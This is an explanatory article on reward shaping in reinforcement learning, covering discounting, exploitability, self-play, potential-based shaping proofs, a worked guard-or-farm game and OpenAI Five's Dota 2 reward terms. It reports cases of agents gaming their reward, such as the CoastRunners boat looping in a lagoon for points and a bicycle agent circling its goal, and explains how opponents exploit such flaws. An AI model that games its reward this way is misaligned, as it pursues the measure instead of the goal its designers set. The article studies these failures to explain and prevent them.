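# Intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning and how opponents exploit them

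## Intermediate rewards, self-play and exploitability

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each step the agent takes in its environment, it receives a number called the reward. Designers write the rule that produces this number (the reward function), and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. If the goal is to win a game, the obvious reward function gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. This is a win-only reward, usually called a sparse reward in papers. Agents learn slowly from it, so designers often add intermediate rewards for steps they expect to lead towards a win, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower.

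An agent with such a reward function will go after gold even when this makes it lose the game, if doing so gives it more total reward, and an opponent who notices can use the gold as bait. But agents also lose in strange ways for reasons unrelated to intermediate rewards. Telling these causes apart requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Learning from a win alone

An agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each available action in each situation. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the game, usually with later rewards counting for less. The difficulty is working out which actions produced the return, which is called the credit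 assignment problem. Most real tasks take a long time and give feedback late, with little indication of which actions caused it, so the agent cannot tell a lucky win from a well-earned one.

Learning from a win-only reward is much harder in long games. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, while *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports about 20,000 steps per game for OpenAI's agent in the team computer game Dota 2. A win-only reward gives a single number for the whole game, so training strengthens the blunders in a won game along with the good moves until the agent has played enough games for the difference to show. If the goal is hard to reach, an untrained agent may make thousands of attempts without receiving any reward to learn from.

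Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the reward for reaching the goal, to speed up learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested it on a small navigation task. Their agent sees only the few cells around it and has to cross a 9-by-9 grid, past a line of lava with one gap. In the baseline, it receives a reward only when it arrives. It learned faster with a bonus based on the shortest open path to the goal. A bonus based on straight-line distance, which doesn't account for the lava, brought no detectable gain over the baseline and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

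Both of those bonuses used potential-based shaping, in which the added rewards cancel over a whole game. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a cruder bonus, which rewarded the agent for every step toward the goal but did not penalize steps away from it. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus.

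This may be because the agent can keep earning rewards by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes six actions and can earn the agent about 0.118. If every step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, repeating this lap forever is worth about 2.0 in total, which is of the same order as the return from walking to the goal.

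### Bonuses that displace the goal

This failure predates modern deep learning. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on guiding agents with language, describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle. The agent learned to ride in circles around the goal, repeatedly collecting its shaping reward.

The best-known case, though, involves no added bonus. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and trained an agent to maximise it.

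The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the boat as its example of badly designed reward shaping. "Shaping" is slightly loose here, since the reward was the game's own score and OpenAI had not added anything to it. But the structure is the same, because the agent receives points for things that normally happen on the way to the goal and can collect them without reaching it. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that this kind of mistake matters more with better learning algorithms. A weaker learner might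 never have found the lagoon, and might have driven a passable race.

### How far ahead an agent looks

The 1% reduction per step in the grid example is an instance of discounting. Training procedures usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, for each step of delay. With a discount factor γ and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

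The weights shrink gradually, so there is no cutoff after which rewards stop counting. The horizon, which is the length of one step divided by 1 − γ, is a convenient measure of how far the agent looks ahead.

Suppose an agent acts ten times a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its horizon is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 seconds. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward one minute away keeps about 0.24%. If a win is worth 100 and a coin is worth 1, a win one minute away has a discounted value of only 0.24, so the agent gets a higher discounted return by taking a coin now, even if that loses the game. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.999, the horizon is 100 seconds and the win is worth about 55, so the agent does better to pass up the coin and win.

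Setting the discount factor as close to 1 as possible brings back the problem that intermediate rewards were meant to ease. The further ahead rewards count, the more decisions share the credit for each reward, and the harder it is to tell which of them earned it.

### Measuring strength against the worst opponent

The environments discussed so far do not work against the agent. In a zero-sum game, however, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so the opponent has an incentive to look for the agent's mistakes.

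*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions for two players. The best response to a strategy is the strategy that does best against it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, and the average result at equilibrium is the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is how far its result against its best response falls below that value.

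In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1. Paper is also the best response to a player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even against the player who always chooses rock, so even a long match between the two would rank them as equals.

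*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examines programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2016, the margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Lisý and Bowling wrote an attacking program that had access to its opponent's strategy. After each action by the opponent, the attacker updates the probability of every private hand the opponent could hold, then picks its own bet by looking one action ahead and assuming that nobody raises afterwards.

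This attacker is crude, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. Yet every competition bot they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Folding every hand would have lost 750, less than a quarter as much. The ranking by exploitability also differed from the competition results. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four bots but had lost to Slumbot.

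A high win rate measures an agent's results against the opponents it played. OpenAI's Dota agent won 99.4% of its games against the public, but 29 teams beat it.

For games too large to search completely, Timbers and colleagues approximate the best response by training a second agent. They freeze the first agent's policy, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent task, and train the second agent only to beat this fixed opponent, the victim. An agent trained this way is called an adversarial policy. Theirs also searches ahead, using the victim's policy. It learned to beat a Go program that had won every game against two older programs, but it relied on how the software scored dead stones, and human players would have counted the games as wins for the victim. In chess, the same method found no exploit once the victim had trained for long enough.

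The attacker's training time helps show how hard a program's weaknesses are to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. However, an attacker needs more training to find the losing line than to beat the program that resigns.

### Why self-play does not settle the matter

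Many game-playing agents learn through self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. This gives them an unlimited supply of opponents at about the right level. It also seems like a natural defence against exploitation, because each copy gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) explains that self-play is an incomplete defence because it makes an agent robust against itself. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent favours rock, its copy learns to play paper. Scissors then becomes the better choice, followed by rock again, and training can repeat this cycle without reaching the equilibrium. Training can also settle on a policy that is stable against similar opponents but weak against others.

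They tested this in Laser Tag, a simple grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam. The self-play agents trained for 25 million steps. New adversaries learned to beat them in fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. Agents that had trained against a population of 20 to 80 separately learning opponents generally took longer to exploit. However, training a protagonist with 20 opponents takes 21 times as much computation as training the protagonist alone.

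### What an opponent adds to a bad reward

Nobody benefits from the boat's laps in the lagoon, but in a zero-sum game an opponent would. A rival who understood the boat's behavior could leave the three targets standing and finish the race undisturbed.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this adversarial optimization. The victim chooses actions using a measure that only approximates its real goal. The measure may be good enough in most situations, but an opponent with a model of the victim can select the situations in which it is worst, so that the victim's pursuit of a high score serves the opponent. Manheim supports the argument with toy models and examples from finance rather than experiments, but the mechanism is simple enough to make the main point plausible. A flaw that matters in one game in a thousand does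 little harm against ordinary opponents, but it may matter in every game against an opponent who can trigger it at will.

An opponent can exploit an agent without knowing its reward function. Human players can watch what the agent pursues, and an adversarial policy can find the weakness by trial and error. So a successful exploit is poor evidence of what caused the weakness. For example, an agent that abandons its base to pick up gold, and loses, could have any of three faults.

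The incentives may be wrong, meaning that some losing way of playing earns more reward than winning. CoastRunners is a very clear example. The boat earned a higher total score by circling than by finishing the race, so only a different reward function would have made it finish, not a longer horizon or practice against better boats.

Alternatively, the horizon may be too short. The agent with the coin still takes it, even though the reward for a win is a hundred times larger. Removing the coins would only partly fix this. With a win-only reward and a horizon of ten seconds, the agent should still prefer a 40% chance of winning immediately to a certain win ten seconds later, because discounting reduces the later win to 37% of its full value.

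Too narrow a range of training opponents can produce the same defeat with a sound reward function and a long horizon. The agent has simply never met anyone who used gold as bait. The Laser Tag agents probably belong here: hitting the other player is the whole point of that game, so their reward matched the goal, and a wider range of opponents made them harder to exploit. (The list is not complete. Much of the poker bots' weakness came from grouping similar cards together to make the game small enough to solve.)

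The faults also compound one another. A small bonus does the most damage when it is close and the win is far away, and self-play will not correct the resulting habit if both copies pursue the same bonus. To find out which fault is responsible, researchers have to change only the reward, the discount factor or the opponents, and then test the agent against a new adversary.

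## A small game worked by hand: how a bonus changes what is worth doing

A game with only two choices per side is small enough to change the reward alone and calculate everything that follows. Take an invented game in which two players each have a base and can collect gold. The agent either guards its base or farms, which means going out for gold. At the same moment, its opponent either attacks the agent's base or farms. These two choices fix the agent's chance of winning:

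| | Opponent attacks | Opponent farms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guards | 80% | 40% |
| Agent farms | 10% | 50% |

Each side receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The two rewards always add up to 1, and because this total is constant, both sides have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game.

If the agent always guards, the opponent can farm and hold it to a 40% win rate, and if it always farms, the opponent can attack and hold it to 10%. If the agent guards with probability p and farms otherwise, it wins 0.1 + 0.7p of its games against an attacker and 0.5 − 0.1p against a farmer. The opponent will pick whichever is lower, so the agent does best where the two are equal, at p = 0.5. It then wins 45% of the time whatever the opponent does.

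By the same calculation, the opponent attacks one time in eight. At that rate, the agent wins 45% of the time whether it guards or farms. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is the equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.45. Attacks are rare at this equilibrium only because the agent guards so often.

### Paying both sides to farm

Now give each side a bonus b for farming and subtract the bonus that the other side receives, so that the total stays constant. If both farm, the bonuses cancel. The agent's rewards become:

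| | Opponent attacks | Opponent farms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guards | 0.8 | 0.4 − b |
| Agent farms | 0.1 + b | 0.5 |

Assume that self-play reaches the equilibrium of this new game. The agent's guarding probability again has to make its two columns equal:

0.8p + (0.1 + b)(1 − p) = (0.4 − b)p + 0.5(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.5 − 1.25b. The chances of winning have not changed, so an adversary that cares only about winning can attack every time and hold the agent to 0.1 + 0.7p = 0.45 − 0.875b. The agent's exploitability is therefore 0.875b. A bonus worth a tenth of a win costs it almost nine percentage points against the worst opponent.

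| Bonus b | Agent guards | Self-play opponent attacks | Agent's wins in self-play | Agent's wins against a constant attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 37.5% | 25% | 43.75% | 36.25% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 37.5% | 40% | 27.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 50% | 33.75% | 18.75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

In this range, the damage comes from the bonus given to the agent's training partner, not from the agent's own bonus. The agent guards just often enough to make attacking no better than farming for the opponent. When the opponent also earns a bonus for farming, less guarding is enough to keep it from attacking. If only the agent received the bonus, and it were deducted from the opponent's reward, the agent would still guard half the time for any b up to 0.7, and the opponent would attack more often. In self-play both sides normally train on the same reward function,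 so the agent learns to guard just enough against opponents that are rewarded for gold, which is too little against an adversary that isn't.

At b = 0.4 the agent stops guarding. Above that, farming is the opponent's best choice whatever the agent does. Attacking an unguarded base earns the opponent 0.9 − b, because the agent collects a bonus meanwhile, and farming earns it 0.5. So both sides farm in every game once training has settled, and the agent never faces the attack that would cut its win rate to 10%. Its self-play results look healthy because it wins 50% of its games, more than the 45% it would win with no bonus.

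More varied opponents might help if the bonus is small enough. With b = 0.5, guarding against a certain attack earns 0.8 and farming earns 0.6, so the agent would learn to guard if more than three quarters of its opponents attacked. With b above 0.7, farming earns more even when an attack is certain, and no mixture of opponents will teach the agent to guard. The adversary sees the same 10% in both cases.

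### How much a small bonus can cost

The figure of 0.875b depends on the percentages in the table. A more general bound needs only the size of the shaping. Suppose that the shaping rewards in any complete play of the game add up to something between −ε and ε, and that the shaped game is still zero-sum. Let v be the value of the true game. Then:

1. In the shaped game, the agent could use its equilibrium strategy from the true game. Shaping can cost that strategy at most ε, so the value of the shaped game is at least v − ε.
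2. By definition, the agent's equilibrium strategy for the shaped game earns at least the shaped game's value against every opponent.
3. Taking the shaping rewards away again lowers this result by at most another ε.

So an agent that has learned the shaped equilibrium gets at least v − 2ε in the true game against any opponent, which means its exploitability is at most 2ε.

Game theorists use similar reasoning for games whose payoffs they can only estimate by simulation. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) defines one game as a uniform ε-approximation of another if no player's payoff differs by more than ε under any combination of strategies, and proves that equilibria carry over with bounded error. The factor of 2 appears in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022), which shows that if payoffs change by at most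 ε, regret changes by at most 2ε. Regret is the most a player could gain by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. The result covers games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum. Regret only measures the agent against its current partners, but the three steps above extend the idea to a guarantee against the worst opponent.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose one option wins 60% of the time and another wins 40%. Shaping that subtracts 0.1 from the better option and adds 0.1 to the worse one makes them equally attractive. An agent could then settle on the worse one and lose 0.2, which is exactly 2ε. In the guard-or-farm game ε equals b, so the actual loss of 0.875b is less than half the bound.

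In practice the bound gives little protection. Bonuses add up over a whole game, so 1,000 bonuses of 0.001 are worth as much as a win. Even in the guard-or-farm game, once b reaches 0.225, the bound allows for an agent that never wins. Designers add shaping to influence the agent, and shaping large enough to do that will often be too large for the bound to mean much.

Subtracting the opponent's bonus from each side's own makes the bonus zero-sum. This doesn't change the equilibrium strategies in the guard-or-farm game, because neither side can affect how much the other farms. In a longer game without the subtraction, though, two copies of an agent could both earn more by leaving each other alone and prolonging the game. Subtracting the opponent's bonus removes that incentive.

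### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper gives a way to add shaping rewards of any size without this risk. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the game. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns something for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays for moving back down.

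Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent passes through states with potentials 0, 2 and 5, and the game then ends in a state with potential 0. The bonuses for the three steps are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. Discounted to the start of the game, they add up to 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0.

This works for any sequence of states. The potential of an intermediate state sᵢ enters the discounted total twice. On arrival the agent receives γΦ(sᵢ), one step before it pays Φ(sᵢ) on leaving. After discounting, these are γⁱΦ(sᵢ) and −γⁱΦ(sᵢ), which cancel. A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends are left:

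total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This removes the gain from stepping back and forth in the grid example, because the step back subtracts the reward that the step forward added. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop of states should add up to zero, so riding a bicycle in circles around its goal would earn no net shaping reward.

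### Why the last potential has to be zero

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choices. The final potential can affect them, because the agent's actions help determine where the game ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, entering the first gives a total of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ. For any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent goes to the state with no reward.

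Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem. The last step then subtracts the whole potential of the state the agent leaves, which cancels anything the agent gained by getting there. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this doesn't work, because the designer could have given the same misleading potentials to the states just before the end.

The rule also applies when the designer stops a training game after a fixed number of steps. The state at that point counts as final and needs a potential of zero for that game, even if it has a different potential when play continues. Giving all final states the same potential would be enough without discounting, but with discounting, a positive final potential is worth more the sooner the game ends, so the agent would have a reason to end it early.

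This condition is easy to miss because a designer who uses gold as the potential will find it natural to count the gold on the last step too.

### The theorem, for one agent and for games

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. Most of the proof is a telescoping sum. If the final potential is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so the policies keep the same ranking.

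They also proved a converse: for any shaping rewards that depend on the states but do not have this form, there is some task in which the shaping changes the optimal policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) uses the same idea for games. If the shaping is not potential-based, it can give two routes to the same state total shaping rewards that differ by some amount Δ. In a task where the route with less shaping has a true reward of Δ/2 and the other has none, the true reward favours the first route by Δ/2, but the shaped reward favours the second by the same amount.

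The converse means that a designer who knows nothing about how a game works can rely only on the potential-based form, though other bonuses aren't always harmful. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that Ng and colleagues needed an assumption about how states can follow one another, and that later work weakened this assumption.

In a game, each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved instead that the equilibria stay the same. If every other player's strategy is fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent task, and shaping subtracts the same starting potential from the return of every strategy it could choose. Its best responses therefore do not change. This is true for every player,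 so shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria.

Lu and colleagues reached this result separately, by showing that shaping lowers a player's equilibrium value in each state by that state's potential. They also proved the converse for games and allowed each player a different potential. Their definition sets the potential of final states to zero. Grześ points out that Devlin and Kudenko, whose proof is for games that go on forever, did not consider this condition.

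The result also fits the 2ε bound. Shaping that adds the same constant to every play of a game causes no distortion, so ε is zero once the constant is removed.

### The same gold, paid back

We can apply this to the guard-or-farm game by adding a moment between the two players' choices and the final result, and ignoring discounting. The potential is b times the difference between the agent's gold and its opponent's, where farming earns one unit of gold. If the agent farms while the opponent attacks, the potential rises from 0 to b and the agent receives b. When the game ends, the potential returns to 0 and the agent loses b. The gains and losses also cancel for the other three combinations of choices, so the total rewards match the original table and the agent still guards half the time, however large b is.

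If the designer leaves the potential at its last value instead of setting it to zero, the agent keeps the bonus instead of losing it at the end of the game. This is the only difference between the harmful bonus and the harmless one, and it makes the rewards exactly those of the shaped table, with the same exploitability.

A bonus that the agent later loses can still speed up learning, because it gives the agent information earlier. According to Lu and colleagues, Ng and colleagues suggested using the true value of each state as its potential. In this game, that means 0.45 at the start and then the chance of winning after the two choices. An agent that farms during an attack would immediately lose 0.35, because its chance of winning drops from 45% to 10%, and one that guards against an attack would gain 0.35. The reward at the end of the game would then average zero, so the agent could judge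 its choice from the first reward, without waiting to see who won. In practice, designers have to guess these percentages. A designer who already knew them could solve the game without training anything.

### The same equilibria can lead to different results

A poor guess does not change the equilibria, but it can change which of them the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small cooperative game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions at the same time. They receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action.

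In each of 100 runs, a pair of agents trained for 100,000 games. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. With a potential that was highest where they matched, this rose to 100%. With a potential that was highest where they failed to match, it fell to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe branch rather than learning to mismatch. The safe branch is still an equilibrium of the original game, and they reached it in about 10,000 games, while agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle.

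Devlin and Kudenko then tried bonuses that were not potential-based. Agents received 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for failing to match, and these bonuses were never subtracted later. Failing to match now earned 30 − 10 = 20, compared with 10 for matching, and the agents learned to do it. Grześ shows that a potential-based bonus can cause the same problem if the final state's potential is not set to zero. He ends this game after two steps and gives the state where the agents fail to match a large enough potential to make failing to match a new equilibrium.

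A repaid bonus can affect the outcome because it changes what the agents try during training. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a learner as adding the potentials to its initial estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents learning together. A bad starting estimate only delays learning for a single agent under the usual convergence conditions, but with several agents it changes the behavior each one encounters from the others, so they may converge to a different outcome.

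This matters less in a two-player zero-sum game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) explains that all equilibria of such a game have the same value, and that a strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another. Every equilibrium strategy therefore has zero exploitability. A potential can affect which equilibrium strategy the agent learns, but the agent won't be exploitable as long as it learns one of them.

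It may not get there, or may take a long time. The straight-line bonus in the lava grid was potential-based but still did harm early in training. A good potential is also harder to choose when there is an opponent. In *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2010) point out that the value of a state depends on how all the players behave from there on, so a state promising against one opponent may be poor against another. Leaving the base unguarded is an advantage against an opponent who only farms, because it frees the agent to collect gold.

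### Conditions that are easy to break

The potentials cancel only if the shaping rewards use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. A designer who rewards the agent for each change in its gold, without discounting, has set the shaping discount factor to 1. If the learner uses 0.95, part of the potential does not cancel, and the agent in effect receives an extra reward of 5% of the potential for every step it remains in a state. It therefore gains from holding gold that it never uses.

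Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used this combination in most of their experiments with agents that carry items between machines in a simulated factory. After a further experiment with matching discount factors, they judged the practical effect negligible in their case. They also note that deep Q-networks, the neural-network learners they used, have not been proven to find an optimal policy even without shaping. The theorem ensures that the agent is solving an equivalent problem, but not that a particular algorithm will solve it.

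The potential does not have to stay fixed during training, although the early proofs assumed that it did. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, took up the case where it changes. The telescoping argument still works if the potential that the agent is paid for on entering a state is the same number that it pays back on leaving. This allows for much more elaborate potentials than a count of gold. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams in a football simulator with a potential computed by a model that compares images with text. It scores how closely a picture of the pitch matches an instruction, such as one asking for cooperative attacking play. They set the final potential to zero and report a higher win rate. (Other researchers let results tune the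 bonuses, without requiring them to cancel.)

### A short horizon stays short

Potential-based shaping also preserves the agent's preference for earlier rewards. The agent described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, would still take a coin now over a win worth 100 that comes a minute, or 600 steps, later.

Suppose the designer tries to fix this by giving every state on the way to the win a potential of 100, and the start and all other states a potential of 0. The first step towards the win now earns a bonus of 99. Each of the next 598 steps brings a penalty of 1, because 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, and the final step brings a penalty of 100. After discounting, the bonus and penalties add up to exactly zero. Early in training, the agent may set off towards the win because of the immediate 99, but it goes back to the coin once it has learned about the later penalties.

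Raising the discount factor would change the agent's preference. A bonus can have the same effect only if the agent keeps some of it, and then the theorem no longer rules out a losing strategy that earns more reward than a winning one. OpenAI modelled the rewards for its Dota agent only loosely on the potential-based form, so the theorem does not cover them.

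## OpenAI Five's reward function and planning horizon

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a character called a hero. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march along them from both sides. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Gold buys equipment, and experience makes a hero stronger. Towers guard the lanes, and barracks stand in each base. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the ancient. A game takes about 45 minutes.

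OpenAI's agent for this game, OpenAI Five, ran five copies of one neural network, one for each hero on its team, and each copy chose an action 7.5 times a second. It trained by self-play over ten months and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Berner and colleagues wanted a policy with the best possible chance of beating professional players, but they trained it to maximise a reward function in which winning was one of 21 terms. Team members chose the terms at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later.

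### What the agent received rewards for

These are the main terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Each hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Each hero on the team |
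| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | The hero who recovers |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero who lands it |

The Aegis is an item that revives its holder after death. To get it, a team has to kill Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. The reward for getting the Aegis equals the reward for winning, and the reward for destroying a barracks is higher.

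A kill brings gold and experience, which OpenAI Five is also rewarded for. Berner and colleagues thought that this reward was too high, so they offset part of it with a penalty for the kill itself. Even with this penalty, the killing blow on a creep earns about 0.4 in total, as much as 67 units of gold.

OpenAI Five receives two thirds of the reward for destroying a building as the building loses health and the last third when it falls, so the agent can learn that attacking a tower is useful long before it manages to destroy one.

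A reward function with this many terms is also easy to get wrong. OpenAI (2018) reported that the version that beat amateur teams that year had trained with a bug that gave a large negative reward whenever a hero reached experience level 25. It won its matches anyway, so the results did not reveal the bug.

### Three corrections

Before using these numbers, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, so that the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. It did this to keep the agents from finding situations in which both sides gain, such as a long game spent collecting gold in peace. The subtraction also rewards defence. When a team loses a tower worth 2.25, each of its heroes loses 2.25, so saving a tower is worth as much as destroying one. For the same reason, each hero on the team that loses the game loses 5.

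However, a zero-sum reward can still be the wrong one. The bonus in the guard-or-farm game was zero-sum, and it made the agent exploitable.

The next correction concerns the five heroes on a team. If each hero kept its own rewards, it would have a reason to take gold that a teammate could use better. If they shared everything, a hero would often receive rewards for things it had no part in, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions were good. OpenAI therefore mixed the two, using a setting called team spirit, written τ. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

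(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero gains 100 units of gold, worth a reward of 0.6. With τ at 0, that hero keeps all of it. With τ at 0.3, the hero receives 0.456 and each teammate receives 0.036. With τ at 1, all five heroes receive 0.12 each.

OpenAI Five's team spirit started at 0.3 and ended at 1. In small test runs, Berner and colleagues found that 0 worked best at the very beginning of training, while heroes were still learning to fight, but that 0.5 soon did better. They expected 1 to be best late in training, since the aim is for the whole team to win, but did not test this.

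The last correction accounts for heroes growing stronger during the game. A hero who struggles to kill one creep early on may later kill several at once, so without the correction most of the reward would come near the end, and training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. To prevent this, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. A unit of gold earns a reward of 0.006 at the start, about 0.0022 at minute 20 and about 0.0006 at minute 45.

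A useful side effect is that the win, which keeps its full value of 5, counts for ten times as much relative to gold at minute 45 as at minute 0. The reward for damaging the ancient shrinks to about 0.5 by minute 45, even though that damage is what ends the game.

### Why the potential-based guarantee does not apply

Berner and colleagues state, without explaining why, that the guarantees of potential-based shaping do not apply to their rewards. The reasons are fairly easy to infer from the list of rewards.

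The reward for health comes close to the potential-based form. A hero that drops from full health to half loses about 0.56 and gets the same amount back when it heals, so it can't profit from getting hurt and recovering. (The scale is curved. Dropping from half health to none costs about 1.44, because damage matters more to a hero who is nearly dead.)

Gold works differently, because a hero keeps the reward for gaining it even after spending the gold or losing it by dying. A hero that gains 1,000 units of gold at the start of the game receives 6, which is more than the reward for winning. It receives a further 0.0006 for each unit it spends without using the courier, which delivers items. OpenAI had good reason not to deduct the reward when the hero spends the gold, because that would have penalised every purchase. The potential could instead be all the gold a hero has ever gained, which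 doesn't fall when the hero buys something. But the final step of the game would then have to take back the whole sum, as it did in the repaid version of the guard-or-farm game, and OpenAI Five's rewards had no such step.

Because the rewards are scaled by game time, even health losses and gains don't fully cancel. A hero that loses health at minute 10 and recovers it at minute 11 earns back about 5% less reward than it lost. The rewards also omit the discount factor that the potential-based formula requires.

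So a losing strategy in Dota could earn more reward than a winning one. There may be no such strategy that matters, though, since gold, towers and the Aegis all help a team win.

### What a distant win is worth

The influence of intermediate rewards relative to a win depends on the planning horizon, H. A reward delayed by time t keeps about e^(−t/H) of its value. The following figures for how much a win counts are calculated from this formula and the published reward weights, not measured from the agent's play.

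Take a hero at minute 20 of a game that its team will win at minute 45, which is 1,500 seconds away. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the win is worth

5 × e^(−1500/180) ≈ 0.0012

and one unit of gold at minute 20 is worth 0.006 × 0.36 ≈ 0.0022. The hero would get more reward from picking up a single unit of gold than from the win. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the win is worth about 0.84, or some 390 units of gold.

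This comparison leaves out two of the corrections, both of which raise the value of winning relative to gold. With team spirit at 1, a hero receives only a fifth of the reward for the gold it gains, while every hero receives the full reward for winning, so a win is worth five times as much gold. The penalty for losing doubles that amount, because the difference between winning and losing is 10 rather than 5. The combined factor of ten applies only late in training. At the initial team spirit of 0.3, the factor is about 2.6.

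| Horizon | Discounted win reward | In units of gold | With team spirit at 1 and the penalty for losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.0012 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 360 seconds | 0.078 | 36 | 360 |
| 840 seconds | 0.84 | 390 | 3,900 |

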